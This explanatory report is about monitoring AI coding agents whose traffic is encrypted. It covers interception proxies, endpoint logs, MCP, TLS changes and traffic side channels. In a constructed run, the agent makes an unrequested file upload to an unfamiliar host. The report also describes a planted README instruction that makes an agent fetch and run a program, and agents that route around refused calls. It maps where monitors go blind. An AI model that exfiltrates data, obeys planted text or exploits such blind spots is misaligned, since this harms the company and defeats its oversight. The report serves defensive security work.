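# Monitoring AI agents when their traffic is encrypted: interception proxies, endpoint detection and zero trust

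## What does an AI agent do on a network, and what must a monitor see?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, running in a loop, chooses actions for other programs (its tools) to carry out. The most familiar kind is the coding agent, which takes a developer's request, then reads files, runs commands and edits code until the model returns a final answer. Companies that allow agents on their machines want to know what they do there, as with any program that can reach company data and passwords.

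Much of that monitoring used to happen on the network. A company sent its traffic through a proxy, a machine that relays requests between its computers and the internet, and security staff read or filtered the traffic there. Most traffic is now encrypted, which makes it hard to read at the proxy and leaves some of it unread, so companies now rely heavily on two other kinds of control. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts sensors on the machine where a program runs to record its processes, files and connections. Zero trust is a security design that grants each access request only after checking identity, device and policy, wherever on the network the request comes from. AI agents strain all of these controls, partly because of how they work.

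### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow its traffic. The agent program on the developer's machine first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the developer's request. It sends the prompt to the model as an API call, a request from one program to another over a defined interface, usually across the network. The reply streams back in pieces and contains either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the agent program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

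The model only outputs text requesting a command, and the agent program on the laptop starts the process that runs it. One step of the agent's work therefore leaves two traces, a connection to the model provider and a process on the laptop, and whoever monitors the agent has to match them.

Codex also resends the whole conversation with every model call, including earlier tool output. A file that the agent reads locally therefore leaves the machine in the next model call. Anyone who can read the last request of a run can see most of the run, except in long runs, where Codex replaces the overlong conversation with a shorter, partly encrypted version.

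Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model's first reply requests a test run, the second requests two files, the third requests an edit and another test run, and the fourth reports success. This makes five tool calls over four replies. Read-only calls from the same reply can run at the same time. By default, the loop has no limit on the number of rounds.

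Some tool calls produce no connection of their own. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded agent logs and network packets together for 3,114 agent runs. When Claude Code searched the web, the traffic was mostly further exchanges with the model's servers, because the agent hands the search to them. When it fetched a particular page, the machine it ran on (here, a cloud server) looked up the site's address and downloaded the content itself. The two actions leave quite different network records, although they are nearly the same to the developer.

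No sharp line separates an agent from a chatbot with a few tools. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and calls a workload agentic when one user request can start an extended loop of model and tool calls with no human input between them. The absence of human input matters most for monitoring.

### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

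An agent has some built-in tools, typically a shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the means to read and edit files. It gets other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, which is the agent application, and servers, which offer tools and data. The host opens one client per server. Each server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The operator of one MCP server can therefore log only part of what the agent did.

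A server may run remotely or on the same machine as the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. These messages never cross the network, so a proxy can't see them, though the server may also open network connections of its own.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

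A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changed what each call carries. Previously, a client could open a session with a remote server, and every later call included the session's identifier. Each call now stands alone, so any copy of a server can answer it, according to the project's announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Monitors can therefore no longer group calls by session identifier. But each call to a remote server must now name the operation and the tool in its headers, and the specification standardizes the names of trace identifiers that can link a call to whatever it triggers downstream. The headers travel inside the encrypted connection, so a gateway that legitimately ends that connection can read them, but an outside observer cannot.

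### Routes to a model

An agent needs a model, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which covers finding unapproved agents on company laptops, lists the ways to reach one. Two of these are aggregators, which resell many providers' models through one interface, and AI gateways, through which an organisation sends its agents' model or tool calls so that it can read, log or refuse them.

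| Route | Examples | What the laptop connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The provider |
| Cloud platform reselling a model | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock | The platform, under the customer's own subdomain |
| Platform hosting open-weight models | Groq, Together AI | The platform |
| Aggregator | OpenRouter | The aggregator, whichever model answers |
| Gateway or relay | Cloudflare AI Gateway, LiteLLM | The gateway; a relay may use any domain name |
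| Local model | Ollama, LM Studio | Nothing outside the laptop |

Users of most agents can switch between these routes by changing one setting. A list of known AI addresses is therefore a reasonable starting point for a monitor, but it is unreliable on its own. It will not detect an agent that uses a local model, even though that agent can still open other connections when its tools need them.

### Encryption and where to watch from

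TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts most connections on the internet. When a program connects, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. The program checks the signature, often through a short chain of further certificates, back to a root certificate that the machine already trusts. If the check succeeds, the two sides agree on fresh keys and encrypt what follows. Someone on the path between them can still see the addresses, the timing, the amount of data and usually the server's name, but not the request or the reply.

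An interception proxy reads encrypted traffic by ending the program's encrypted connection at the proxy and opening a second one to the real server. This works when the program trusts a root certificate belonging to the proxy's owner.

The other place to watch from is the endpoint, the laptop, server or container running the program. Content is readable there before encryption and after decryption, though a given sensor may not collect it.

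An organisation that cannot apply a safeguard may substitute another that is meant to give comparable protection. Auditors call the substitute a compensating control. For example, a company that cannot decrypt an agent's connection to its model provider might rely on endpoint sensors. Whether the sensors give comparable protection depends on what the company wanted the decrypted traffic for.

### A constructed run

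The rest of this report uses one hypothetical example to discuss every control. A developer asks a coding agent on a company laptop to fix a failing test. The agent reaches its model through the provider's own API. In 90 seconds, it makes 12 model calls and 24 tool calls.

| Seconds | What the agent does | Model calls | Tool calls | New connection to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | Runs the tests in a shell, reads the failing test and the source | 2 | 5 | None |
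| 14–38 | Checks the installed libraries, downloads a newer version of one | 3 | 6 | Package registry |
| 38–58 | Fetches recent code changes with the developer's token | 2 | 5 | Code host |
| 58–70 | Edits a source file, runs the tests again | 2 | 4 | None |
| 70–74 | Runs a shell command that sends a file from the project folder, in a two-second upload | 1 | 1 | An unfamiliar host |
| 74–90 | Runs the tests a last time, saves the fix to the code host, reports that the test passes | 2 | 3 | Code host |

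A package registry is a public store of software libraries, a code host keeps a team's source code, and a token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password.

A run with 24 tool calls is on the heavy side but still ordinary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is based on logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median request needed only two tool calls, while the busiest tenth needed 30 or more. On average, a request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, which works out at roughly one model call every 29 seconds. The constructed agent's pace of one every 7.5 seconds is less typical. Slow tools account for a good part of the difference, since the 4 percent of tool calls that lasted over a minute took up 85 percent of all tool time. An agent on a project with quick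 tests could plausibly match the constructed pace. The logs come from the research group's own use, so other companies' agents may well behave differently.

### Four questions for a monitor

A security team that looks into the run afterwards, or tries to step in while it is under way, needs answers to four questions:

1. Which agent acted, and for whom?
2. What did it do?
3. Was it allowed to?
4. Why did it do it?

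The same questions apply to a person at a keyboard or a fixed script that runs every night. They are all harder to answer for an agent, mostly because it acts with its user's permissions and chooses its steps as it goes.

In the example, account names don't show whether the developer or the agent acted. The code host receives the developer's token and records the developer's name, and the shells on the laptop run under the developer's account. A local server added through MCP also "runs with your user account permissions", according to the Model Context Protocol guide to connecting local servers. A nightly script may use someone's account too, but it can be traced through its file and schedule. An agent may also hand part of the job to a copy of itself. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics (2026)* describes a delegation tool with which a main agent starts a subagent, so any given command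 could have come from at least two agents. MCP helps a little. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes for July recommends that clients identify themselves on each request, but this identification is a self-reported application name and version, and doesn't name the person behind the request.

Every tool call has a name, but the names reveal little about what the agent did. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues gathered, three tools made up more than 80 percent of all calls. For Claude Code, these were the shell, the file reader and the file editor. The test run and the upload in the constructed example are both shell calls, so a monitor that records only "started a shell" captures almost nothing about this run. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* sensibly concludes that one has to look at the commands and not merely count the calls.

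The developer's account has technical permission to read the file and to open a connection to a new host, so ordinary access checks might well let the upload through even if company policy forbids an agent to send that file to that host. Canale and Soulis argue that the useful test for an agent is whether the tool is authorised, not whether its behaviour looks malicious, because an agent is designed to take the actions its user asked for.

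The first half of that seems right, but the reason given for it is too generous. The developer asked for a passing test, and nobody asked for the upload, which an approved agent could have made as easily as an unapproved one. So a monitor has to assess individual actions as well as the choice of tool.

Many companies leave some of that judging to the agent's own permission settings, which can approve some tools automatically and ask a human about others. Anthropic notes that after a refusal the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A reviewer who finds a refusal in the log therefore also needs to see the calls that came after it.

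The reason for an action is the hardest thing to recover. The model may have sent the file to a debugging service because it expected useful advice, because the developer had mentioned the service in an earlier message, or because the agent had read an instruction that somebody had planted for it. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes this last case with a coding assistant that downloads a project whose introductory file contains a line telling the AI to fetch and run a program. The agent adds the instruction to its plan and follows it. In the constructed run, the process and the two seconds of traffic would be the same in all three cases. Security researchers call this distance between a purpose and the low-level events that record it the semantic gap.

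A reviewer can read a script before it runs, but an agent's model chooses each step during the run, and text it reads along the way can change the next one. A reviewer can ask a person for their reasons, but the best evidence of an agent's reasons is its trajectory, the ordered sequence of instructions, decisions, tool calls and results. Claude Code and Codex both log each session by default, and Zhu and colleagues found that the logs hold the user's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results in plain text. A planted instruction would appear in such a log as part of a tool result. Both products store the model's reasoning in encrypted form, though the example Bolin prints also includes a short readable summary.

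Dehghantanha also asks whether a reviewer can trust an agent's logs, since an attacker might try to cover their tracks. This is a real concern for a log on the developer's own laptop, where the agent runs with the developer's rights.

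## How do interception proxies read encrypted traffic, and why are they no longer enough?

An interception proxy can answer in a server's place only if the program making the connection trusts the proxy owner's root certificate. Otherwise, the program rejects the proxy's certificate and ends the connection.

### Interception step by step

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, describe the procedure for HTTPS, the web's protocol carried over TLS. For the coding agent's connection to its code host, it would go like this:

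1. An administrator installs the proxy's root certificate on the laptop. On company machines, as Fisher and Valenta, in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, point out, this often happens without the user doing anything.
2. A program on the laptop tries to connect to the code host, and the company's network settings route the connection to the proxy.
3. The proxy makes a new certificate carrying the code host's name, signs it with its own key and presents it to the program.
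4. The program follows the signature back to the proxy's root, finds that root on its trusted list and completes the handshake. It now shares encryption keys with the proxy.
5. The proxy opens another TLS connection to the real code host. It should check the real certificate at this point, because the program will never see it.
6. The proxy decrypts each request, scans, logs or blocks it, and encrypts whatever it lets through for the code host. Replies take the same route back.

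The proxy can read the content without cracking any encryption because both connections are ordinary TLS connections that end at the proxy. Users seldom notice, since they would have to open the certificate and check who signed it. Antivirus programs often use the same method on the laptop itself and add their own root certificate during installation. Security documents also call the procedure "TLS inspection" or "break and inspect".

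Many websites have their own proxy in front of their servers, run by a company such as Cloudflare. This proxy also reads the traffic, but it holds a genuine certificate, so the laptop doesn't need an extra root certificate. The agent's employer can't use it to read the traffic, because it is run on the website's behalf.

### Passive decryption with the server's key

An older method reads traffic without taking part in the connection. It relies on how programs and servers commonly agreed on keys in earlier versions of TLS. The program chose a random secret, encrypted it with the server's public RSA key and sent it to the server, and both sides derived their encryption keys from that secret. Anyone with a recording of the traffic and a copy of the server's private key could recover the secret and decrypt the whole connection.

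Companies therefore gave monitoring devices copies of their servers' private keys. Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, note that such a key decrypts past, present and future traffic for as long as the key lasts. They add that sharing the key gives a device more privilege than it needs to view the traffic. The holder could, for example, pose as the server.

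Forward secrecy means that a stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt earlier connections. TLS gets it from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which in its textbook form uses two public numbers, a base g and a large prime p. The program picks a random number a and sends gᵃ mod p. The server picks a random number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, modulo p. Both get gᵃᵇ mod p and derive the encryption keys from it. A listener sees the two numbers sent but has no practical way to compute gᵃᵇ mod p from them. Both sides discard a and b afterwards. The server now uses its long-term key only to sign the exchange and prove its identity, so a monitoring device with a copy of that key can't decrypt the traffic.

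Forward secrecy was optional in TLS 1.2 and is the default in TLS 1.3, which was published in 2018 and dropped RSA key exchange. A company could keep its internal servers on TLS 1.2 to preserve the old method, but that gets less attractive each year. Stanger (2026) says that all versions before TLS 1.3 are frozen and won't get post-quantum cryptography, the algorithms meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

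The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with banks and equipment makers on ways to keep internal traffic readable under TLS 1.3. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide. The 2024 draft by Souppaya and colleagues sets out three approaches:

- The server uses the same Diffie-Hellman number b for a limited period, and a key store keeps a copy. An authorised device can compute gᵃᵇ from the recorded traffic until the store deletes b.
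- The company collects the encryption keys of each connection and stores them for as long as it needs the traffic.
- An interception proxy inside the data centre ends and reopens the connections, as in the six steps above.

Storing b weakens forward secrecy for a chosen period instead of abandoning it, which seems a sensible compromise for a bank's internal systems. But the organisation must control the server. According to NIST's release announcement, *Now Available*, the guide covers application servers in an organisation's own data centres.

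Passive decryption never covered an agent's connections to the model provider, the package registry or the public code host, because the developer's employer never had those services' private keys. The common claim that TLS 1.3 made agents' traffic unreadable is therefore wrong about these connections. TLS 1.3 did stop passive decryption where an agent calls the company's own servers, such as an internal database or a remote MCP server, but the NIST methods can restore it.

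### How common interception became

Nearly all web traffic is now encrypted. The 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Security* reports that 98.8 percent of requests in its crawl of mobile web pages used HTTPS, and that the share of mobile homepages using it rose from 95.6 to 97.3 percent in a year. The crawl covers websites, not the services that agents call, but there is little reason to think model providers encrypt less. A company that wants to read traffic at a proxy must therefore decrypt almost all of it.

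Durumeric and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how many connections are intercepted. Their method uses the opening message of a TLS handshake, in which a program lists the protocol versions, ciphers and extensions it supports. Each major browser sends a characteristic list. The browser also gives its name and version in the web request's User-Agent header. If a proxy has intervened, the User-Agent still comes from the browser but the handshake comes from the proxy, and the two don't match. For example, if the User-Agent is Firefox's but the handshake lists a cipher that Firefox has never supported, the connection has almost certainly been intercepted.

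The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion handshakes at three places. At the Firefox update servers they needed no User-Agent, because only certain versions of Firefox connect there. They then graded the security of each intercepted handshake and compared it with what the browser would have offered without interception.

| Where they measured | When | Intercepted | Less secure, of those intercepted | Severely broken, of those intercepted |
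|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Popular e-commerce sites | August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker on the path could intercept and decrypt the connection between the proxy and the website. The figures for lost security come from the paper's results, but its introduction gives higher ones (97, 32 and 54 percent) without explaining the difference, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The Cloudflare rate is also uncertain, because the researchers lowered it from 31 percent by removing networks and handshakes where automated traffic was probably posing as a browser.

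Antivirus software, rather than employers, did much of this interception. Among the intercepted e-commerce connections where the researchers could identify the product, 58 percent went through antivirus software and 35 percent through corporate proxies. If the unidentified connections split the same way, corporate proxies read about 2 percent of all connections to those sites.

Fisher and Valenta repeated the measurement on Cloudflare's network in March 2019. They found that 18.6 percent of connections from browsers they could recognise were intercepted. The figure was 11.3 percent when they used a counting method closer to the earlier study's, and they concluded that interception had hardly changed in two years.

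Both studies compare browsers' handshakes with the expected ones, so they provide little evidence about agents. Coding agents and their tools are mostly command-line programs, which the 2017 researchers treated as a source of noise. Companies could be intercepting a far higher share of agent connections on managed laptops, or a far lower share elsewhere.

### The risks of inspection and the case for it

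Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve corporate proxies in early 2016. With default settings, eleven weakened the connection, and five introduced severe vulnerabilities. One did not check the real server's certificate at all. Among e-commerce connections that showed signs of a network proxy, 62 percent had become less secure and 58 percent were severely broken. The proxies tested were trial versions, and administrators could have configured many of them better. The results are also dated, since a decade of updates has presumably fixed many of the problems.

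When traffic passes through an interception proxy, the program can't check the real server's certificate, so it relies on the proxy to do so. If the proxy accepts a forged certificate, the program receives altered content without any warning. This is worse for a coding agent than for most programs, because the agent installs the libraries it downloads and may follow instructions in the text it reads.

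The US National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory on managing these risks in November 2019. In *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), CISA, the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, encouraged administrators to apply the advisory where appropriate.

Even a carefully built proxy creates two new targets. It gathers everyone's decrypted traffic in one place, and it holds a signing key that a thief could use to impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the proxy's root certificate. A badly made root certificate adds further danger. Fisher and Valenta cite a brand of wireless headphones that was found in November 2018 to require users to install one with insecure parameters, which could have let attackers impersonate other sites and read traffic. An agent's decrypted traffic is especially sensitive because it contains source code, the developer's token for the code host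 and often the API key to which model use is billed.

Souppaya and colleagues argue that companies should still keep their network visibility. A compromised machine may fail to report what an observer on the network would notice. Some devices keep poor logs or none. A session may pass through several machines, none of which records all of it. According to the draft, relying on endpoints alone would also mean collecting and storing terabytes of logs through separate infrastructure.

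Companies that sell inspection products helped to write that draft, and parts of it seem to favour their products, such as the claim that network data is the only line of defence once a machine is compromised. But the point about compromised machines is sound and applies well to agents, which may be able to change a log on the laptop but normally have no access to the proxy's log.

Durumeric and colleagues, by contrast, lean against HTTPS interception by antivirus software. They urge its makers to reconsider whether the practice is responsible, since the software already runs on the machine and can read files and browser memory. The two positions are compatible, because a proxy adds most when it watches from outside the machine, and antivirus software running inside it adds little of that independence.

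### What each change breaks

Several later changes to encryption and working habits have each disabled some kind of inspection. They affect different things, though people often lump them together as "encryption defeats interception".

| Change | What it takes away | What an interception proxy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forward secrecy | Passive decryption with the server's long-term key | Read the content |
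| Encrypted server certificates (TLS 1.3) | Identifying a site by its certificate from outside | Read the content |
| Certificate pinning | Substitution, where the program enforces the pin | Block the connection or let it pass unread |
| Client certificates | The proxy's own login to the server | Block the connection or let it pass unread |
| Encrypted Client Hello | Reading the server's name from outside | Read the content, if the client accepts its certificate |
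| QUIC | Inspection by equipment that only handles older transport | Block QUIC, after which most programs use ordinary TLS |
| Work outside the office | Everything, if traffic takes another route | Nothing until the company routes the traffic back |
| A program's own list of roots | Substitution, if that list lacks the proxy's root | Read the content once an administrator adds the root |

TLS 1.2 sends the server's certificate unencrypted, so a monitoring device can record which organisation the server belongs to without decrypting any traffic. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the device has to rely on the server's IP address and the server name that the program sends when it starts the connection. An interception proxy can still read the certificate because the server sends it to the proxy.

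A program that pins a certificate accepts only a specific key, or a small set of keys, for a given server. The proxy's substitute certificate has a different key, so a program that enforces the pin refuses to connect, even if the machine trusts the proxy's root. Durumeric and colleagues note that, contrary to a common belief, pinning did not protect web browsing from a company's proxy, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari all skipped the pin check when a certificate led back to a root that an administrator had installed locally. Pinning does stop interception in programs that make no such exception, so a company that wants those programs to work has to let their connections through without decrypting them.

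**Client certificates.** Usually only the server proves its identity during the handshake, but some servers also require the client to present a certificate and sign the handshake with the matching private key. The proxy can pose as the server when it connects to the program, but it doesn't have the program's private key, and it can't reuse the program's signature because that signature covers a different handshake. The server therefore rejects the proxy's connection. A company could give the proxy its own client certificate if the server's operator agreed to accept it. This problem probably matters more for calls between company systems, where client certificates are fairly common, than for calls to public websites.

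Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server's name, which has been the most useful thing an observer could read in an otherwise encrypted connection. The name is in the program's opening message, the Client Hello, because a machine that hosts many sites has to know which certificate to send. Under the standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the program encrypts its real opening message with a key that the server's operator has published. It then places the result inside an outer message that carries only a "public name", which many sites can share. An observer learns which hosting company the program is contacting, but not which of its sites. Programs that support ECH should also send a meaningless decoy when they have no key for a server, so an observer can't tell from the presence of the ECH field whether a real name is hidden.

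An interception proxy that doesn't support ECH ignores the unfamiliar field and behaves as if the program had asked for the public name. If the program accepts the proxy's certificate for that name, it can treat ECH as switched off for this server and try again with the real name readable. Otherwise, the connection fails. A proxy whose root certificate the program doesn't trust therefore can't forge the signal to switch ECH off. According to the standard, a company can also disable ECH by policy on managed machines, provided the program applies the setting.

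ECH therefore most affects devices that filter only by server name. It also affects proxies that decrypt selectively, because many of them use the server name to decide which connections to decrypt.

Most encrypted web traffic long ran over TCP, which delivers data reliably and in order. QUIC is a newer transport protocol that has TLS 1.3 encryption built in and runs over UDP, a simpler protocol. A proxy designed for TLS over TCP can't take part in a QUIC connection. Newer proxies may support QUIC, so the problem is mostly one of replacing equipment. Companies with older proxies usually block QUIC at the firewall, which makes browsers and most other programs fall back to TCP. The 2025 Web Almanac found that the share of sites using QUIC was still growing, but only by 0.8 percent.

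**Location and trust lists.** The remaining two changes concern where computers connect from and which root certificates programs trust, and have little to do with protocol design. A laptop at home reaches the internet directly unless the company routes its traffic through a private tunnel or a cloud proxy. Installing a root certificate in the operating system works only for programs that use the operating system's trust list. Firefox had its own list, which Durumeric and colleagues think is probably why they found the least interception there. Administrators could add a root to Firefox separately, but not all of them did. Many programming languages and command-line tools also come with their own lists.

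Researchers have also tried to make inspection part of the protocol. Durumeric and colleagues describe two such designs. Multi-context TLS lets both ends name the intermediaries they permit and control which data each one can read. BlindBox lets a device search encrypted traffic for suspicious patterns without reading the rest. Proposals of this kind to the standards groups met "great hostility" because many engineers oppose any built-in access for third parties, and TLS 1.3 contains neither design.

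### Which agents a proxy can still read

Interception still works when the organisation controls the machine, the traffic passes through the proxy, and the program accepts the proxy's root certificate. TLS 1.3 does not prevent it under those conditions. A proxy can therefore read the traffic of a coding agent on a well-managed office laptop, but encryption does defeat interception for many other agents.

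The condition about roots is harder to meet for an agent than for a browser because an agent's traffic comes from many programs. In the 90-second run, the agent program calls the model, a package manager contacts the registry, a version-control tool contacts the code host, and a shell command sends the file. Each may use a different TLS library with its own list of trusted roots, so the proxy might read three of these connections and break the fourth. If a tool rejects the proxy's certificate, the tool call returns an error to the agent, and the model chooses its next step based on that error. A person would probably ask the IT department, but an agent may try something else within seconds, possibly something the administrator would not want.

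Agents on company servers often run in containers, which are isolated environments that a system starts from a prepared image and deletes afterwards. A container has only the root certificates included in its image. The company can easily add the proxy's root to images it builds itself, but if a developer downloads a public image, the programs in it will reject the proxy's substitute certificates until someone adds the root.

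A personal laptop meets none of the three conditions unless its owner has agreed to company management. An agent that runs on its vendor's cloud machines meets none of them either. If a developer starts such an agent from an office browser, the proxy can read that exchange, but not the agent's own downloads and uploads, which begin in the vendor's data centre. Even an agent on a managed laptop may run web searches on the provider's servers. The proxy can then read any results in the model's reply, but not the searches themselves.

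Companies also choose to leave some traffic encrypted, commonly to banking and health sites, because decrypting it would expose details of employees' private lives. In many countries, privacy and employment law restricts how far an employer may monitor staff, and may require notice or consultation beforehand. Writing for NIST, Souppaya and colleagues note that people tend to assume a TLS connection is private, and advise organisations to make sure users know when their connections are inspected.

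An exemption applies to a destination, regardless of who connects to it. If a company exempts a bank's site to protect its employees' privacy, the proxy also won't inspect a bookkeeping agent's traffic to that bank. Most exemption lists were written when the traffic came from people using browsers, so a company that adopts agents would benefit from reviewing its list.

Exempting the connection to the model provider from decryption weakens monitoring more than any other exemption. There are still decent reasons to do it. The conversation can include personal data, such as customer records that the agent read while looking for a fault, and decrypting it means storing that data again at the proxy, perhaps many times. Codex resends earlier tool output, so if the agent read a source file after the second of twelve calls, a proxy that logs every request in full would record the file ten times.

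### What the proxy would record of the 90-second run

The proxy would record much more than someone could infer from the network connections alone if the developer's laptop were in the office, every program accepted the company's root certificate, and the company had exempted no traffic.

| Connection | If the proxy decrypts it | If the proxy lets it pass unread |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 12 requests and replies, with the developer's instruction, the requested tool calls and their results | The provider's address, and the times and amounts of data |
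| Package registry | The library's name and version, and the downloaded file | The registry's address, and the time and size of the download |
| Code host | The project, the changes fetched and saved, and the developer's token | The code host's address, and the times and amounts of data |
| Unfamiliar host | The file itself and the request that carried it | An address never seen before, and a two-second upload of a certain size |

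The entry for the model provider is the most valuable because it would include all 24 tool calls, even the test runs and file reads that opened no connection of their own.

Like the agent's own session log, this record would help explain why the agent sent the file. The model's reasoning might still be unreadable, because Codex and Claude Code encrypt it separately and removing the TLS layer does not decrypt it.

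The proxy is less reliable for identifying which program sent the traffic. It can identify the laptop and often the logged-in user, and the model requests probably carry the agent's name in their User-Agent header. But the upload comes from a shell command, so its header would name the command-line tool, if anything. To link the upload to the agent, a reviewer has to find the command in the model's reply from a moment earlier and match the destination. This is straightforward with one agent on the laptop, but harder with several agents and a developer typing commands in another window, because the proxy can't identify which process opened a connection.

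The conversation also contains only what the agent program reports about what happened on the laptop. The proxy can capture the model's request for a test run and the output the program returned, but not what else the tests started or which files they changed. If the tests deleted a folder without printing a message, the proxy's record would not show it.

A proxy can block traffic as well as record it. Fisher and Valenta describe data loss prevention, in which a company's proxy checks outgoing content for sensitive information before forwarding it. Such a check could hold back the file during the two-second upload, which is far too short for a human to step in. But the proxy would have to either recognise the file as sensitive or treat every unfamiliar host as suspect. A coding agent that often fetches documentation and libraries from new places would constantly trigger the second rule, and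 the company might soon relax it.

If the company exempts the model provider from interception, the proxy no longer records the developer's instruction, the local tool calls or any sign of a planted instruction, but it still records the file on its way to the unfamiliar host. If the tool that sends the file also rejects the proxy's certificate, and the company lets such connections through so that developers can work, the proxy doesn't record the file either. Its log then contains the addresses, times and amounts of data for those two connections, and the server names where ECH does not hide them.

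## What can be learned from agent traffic without decrypting it?

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from encrypted connections without reading their content. It needs no root certificate and no cooperation from the program, so it works on connections that an interception proxy has to let through undecrypted. Anyone else on the path, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can use it equally well.

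### What an observer still has

| What stays readable | What it suggests | What blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination address | Which company runs the server | Shared hosting, aggregators, relays |
| Name lookup | The site the program is about to contact | Encrypted lookups |
| Server name in the handshake | The site | Encrypted Client Hello |
| Packet sizes and directions | The length of each request and of each piece of the reply | Padding, grouping of pieces |
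| Timing | Pauses while a model computes, a tool runs or a person types | Network delays |
| Total volume | Large uploads and downloads | Compression |
| The client's opening message | The TLS library behind the program | Many programs using the same library |

A name lookup is a program's request to the Domain Name System (DNS) for the address that belongs to a name. The request is often unencrypted, and on an office network it usually goes to the company's own DNS server, which can log it.

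The lists of ciphers and extensions in the client's opening message can reveal a proxy, and they can also help identify a program. JA3 and JA4 condense these lists into a short label, called a fingerprint. JA3 joins the lists in the order they arrive and hashes the result. Some browsers have since begun to shuffle their extensions, which changes their JA3 value from one connection to the next, so JA4 sorts the lists first. Either label identifies a TLS library and its settings, so a home-made agent and a nightly backup script may well have the same fingerprint if both are written in Python.

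### Why a streamed reply leaves a pattern

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Most services stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS encrypts each piece but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

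where C is a small constant. An observer who knows C, and the fixed data that the service sends along with each token, can subtract both and get the length of the token. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." becomes 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1, counting the space before each word. Some services used to resend the whole reply so far with every new token, and there the difference between two consecutive messages gave the same number.

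The gaps between pieces of a streamed reply also carry information, because their length depends on the model and the hardware it runs on. Agent traffic follows a longer cycle too, in which the agent sends a request, receives a streamed reply, pauses for a tool, and sends the next request.

### Reconstructing replies and guessing topics

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) reconstructed text from token lengths. They trained one language model to translate a sequence of lengths into the opening sentence of a reply, and another to continue from the sentence already guessed. They trained both on GPT-4 replies, since assistants have a recognisable style and repeat stock phrases. The published paper reports that the method accurately reconstructed 27 percent of replies and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

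These figures make the method look more effective than it is. The preprint, which reports slightly higher figures (29 and 55 percent), shows that they apply to the first segment of a reply, roughly its opening sentence. Over whole replies, the shares drop to about 5 and 38 percent. The test for a correct topic was also lenient. Weiss and colleagues counted a guess about foods that help weight loss as correct when the real sentence was about foods that help mental focus.

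The attack worked on real traffic captured from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Major providers have since started to group tokens and pad messages, which largely stops this kind of reconstruction, according to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried the easier task of detecting whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. They sent each of 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing up to 100 times and mixing them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on phrasings held back from training.

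The study's main score averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. According to the study's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 percent, but its table shows only 13 at 98 or higher and 17 above 97. Conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to classify, with scores between 71 and 84 percent.

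McDonald and Bar Or also projected these results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, the projection gives 100 percent precision at 20 percent recall, but this rests on little data. For four of these models, precision falls to 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that drop. A sample of this size can't show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. The paper recommends a conservative reading, and Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), calls the precision figures projections.

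The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025, and by November OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the reply. On Microsoft's cloud, this lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. In simulations of two other defences on the same model, grouping tokens in fives lowered the score by 3.5 points, and inserting dummy packets lowered it by 4.8 points but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

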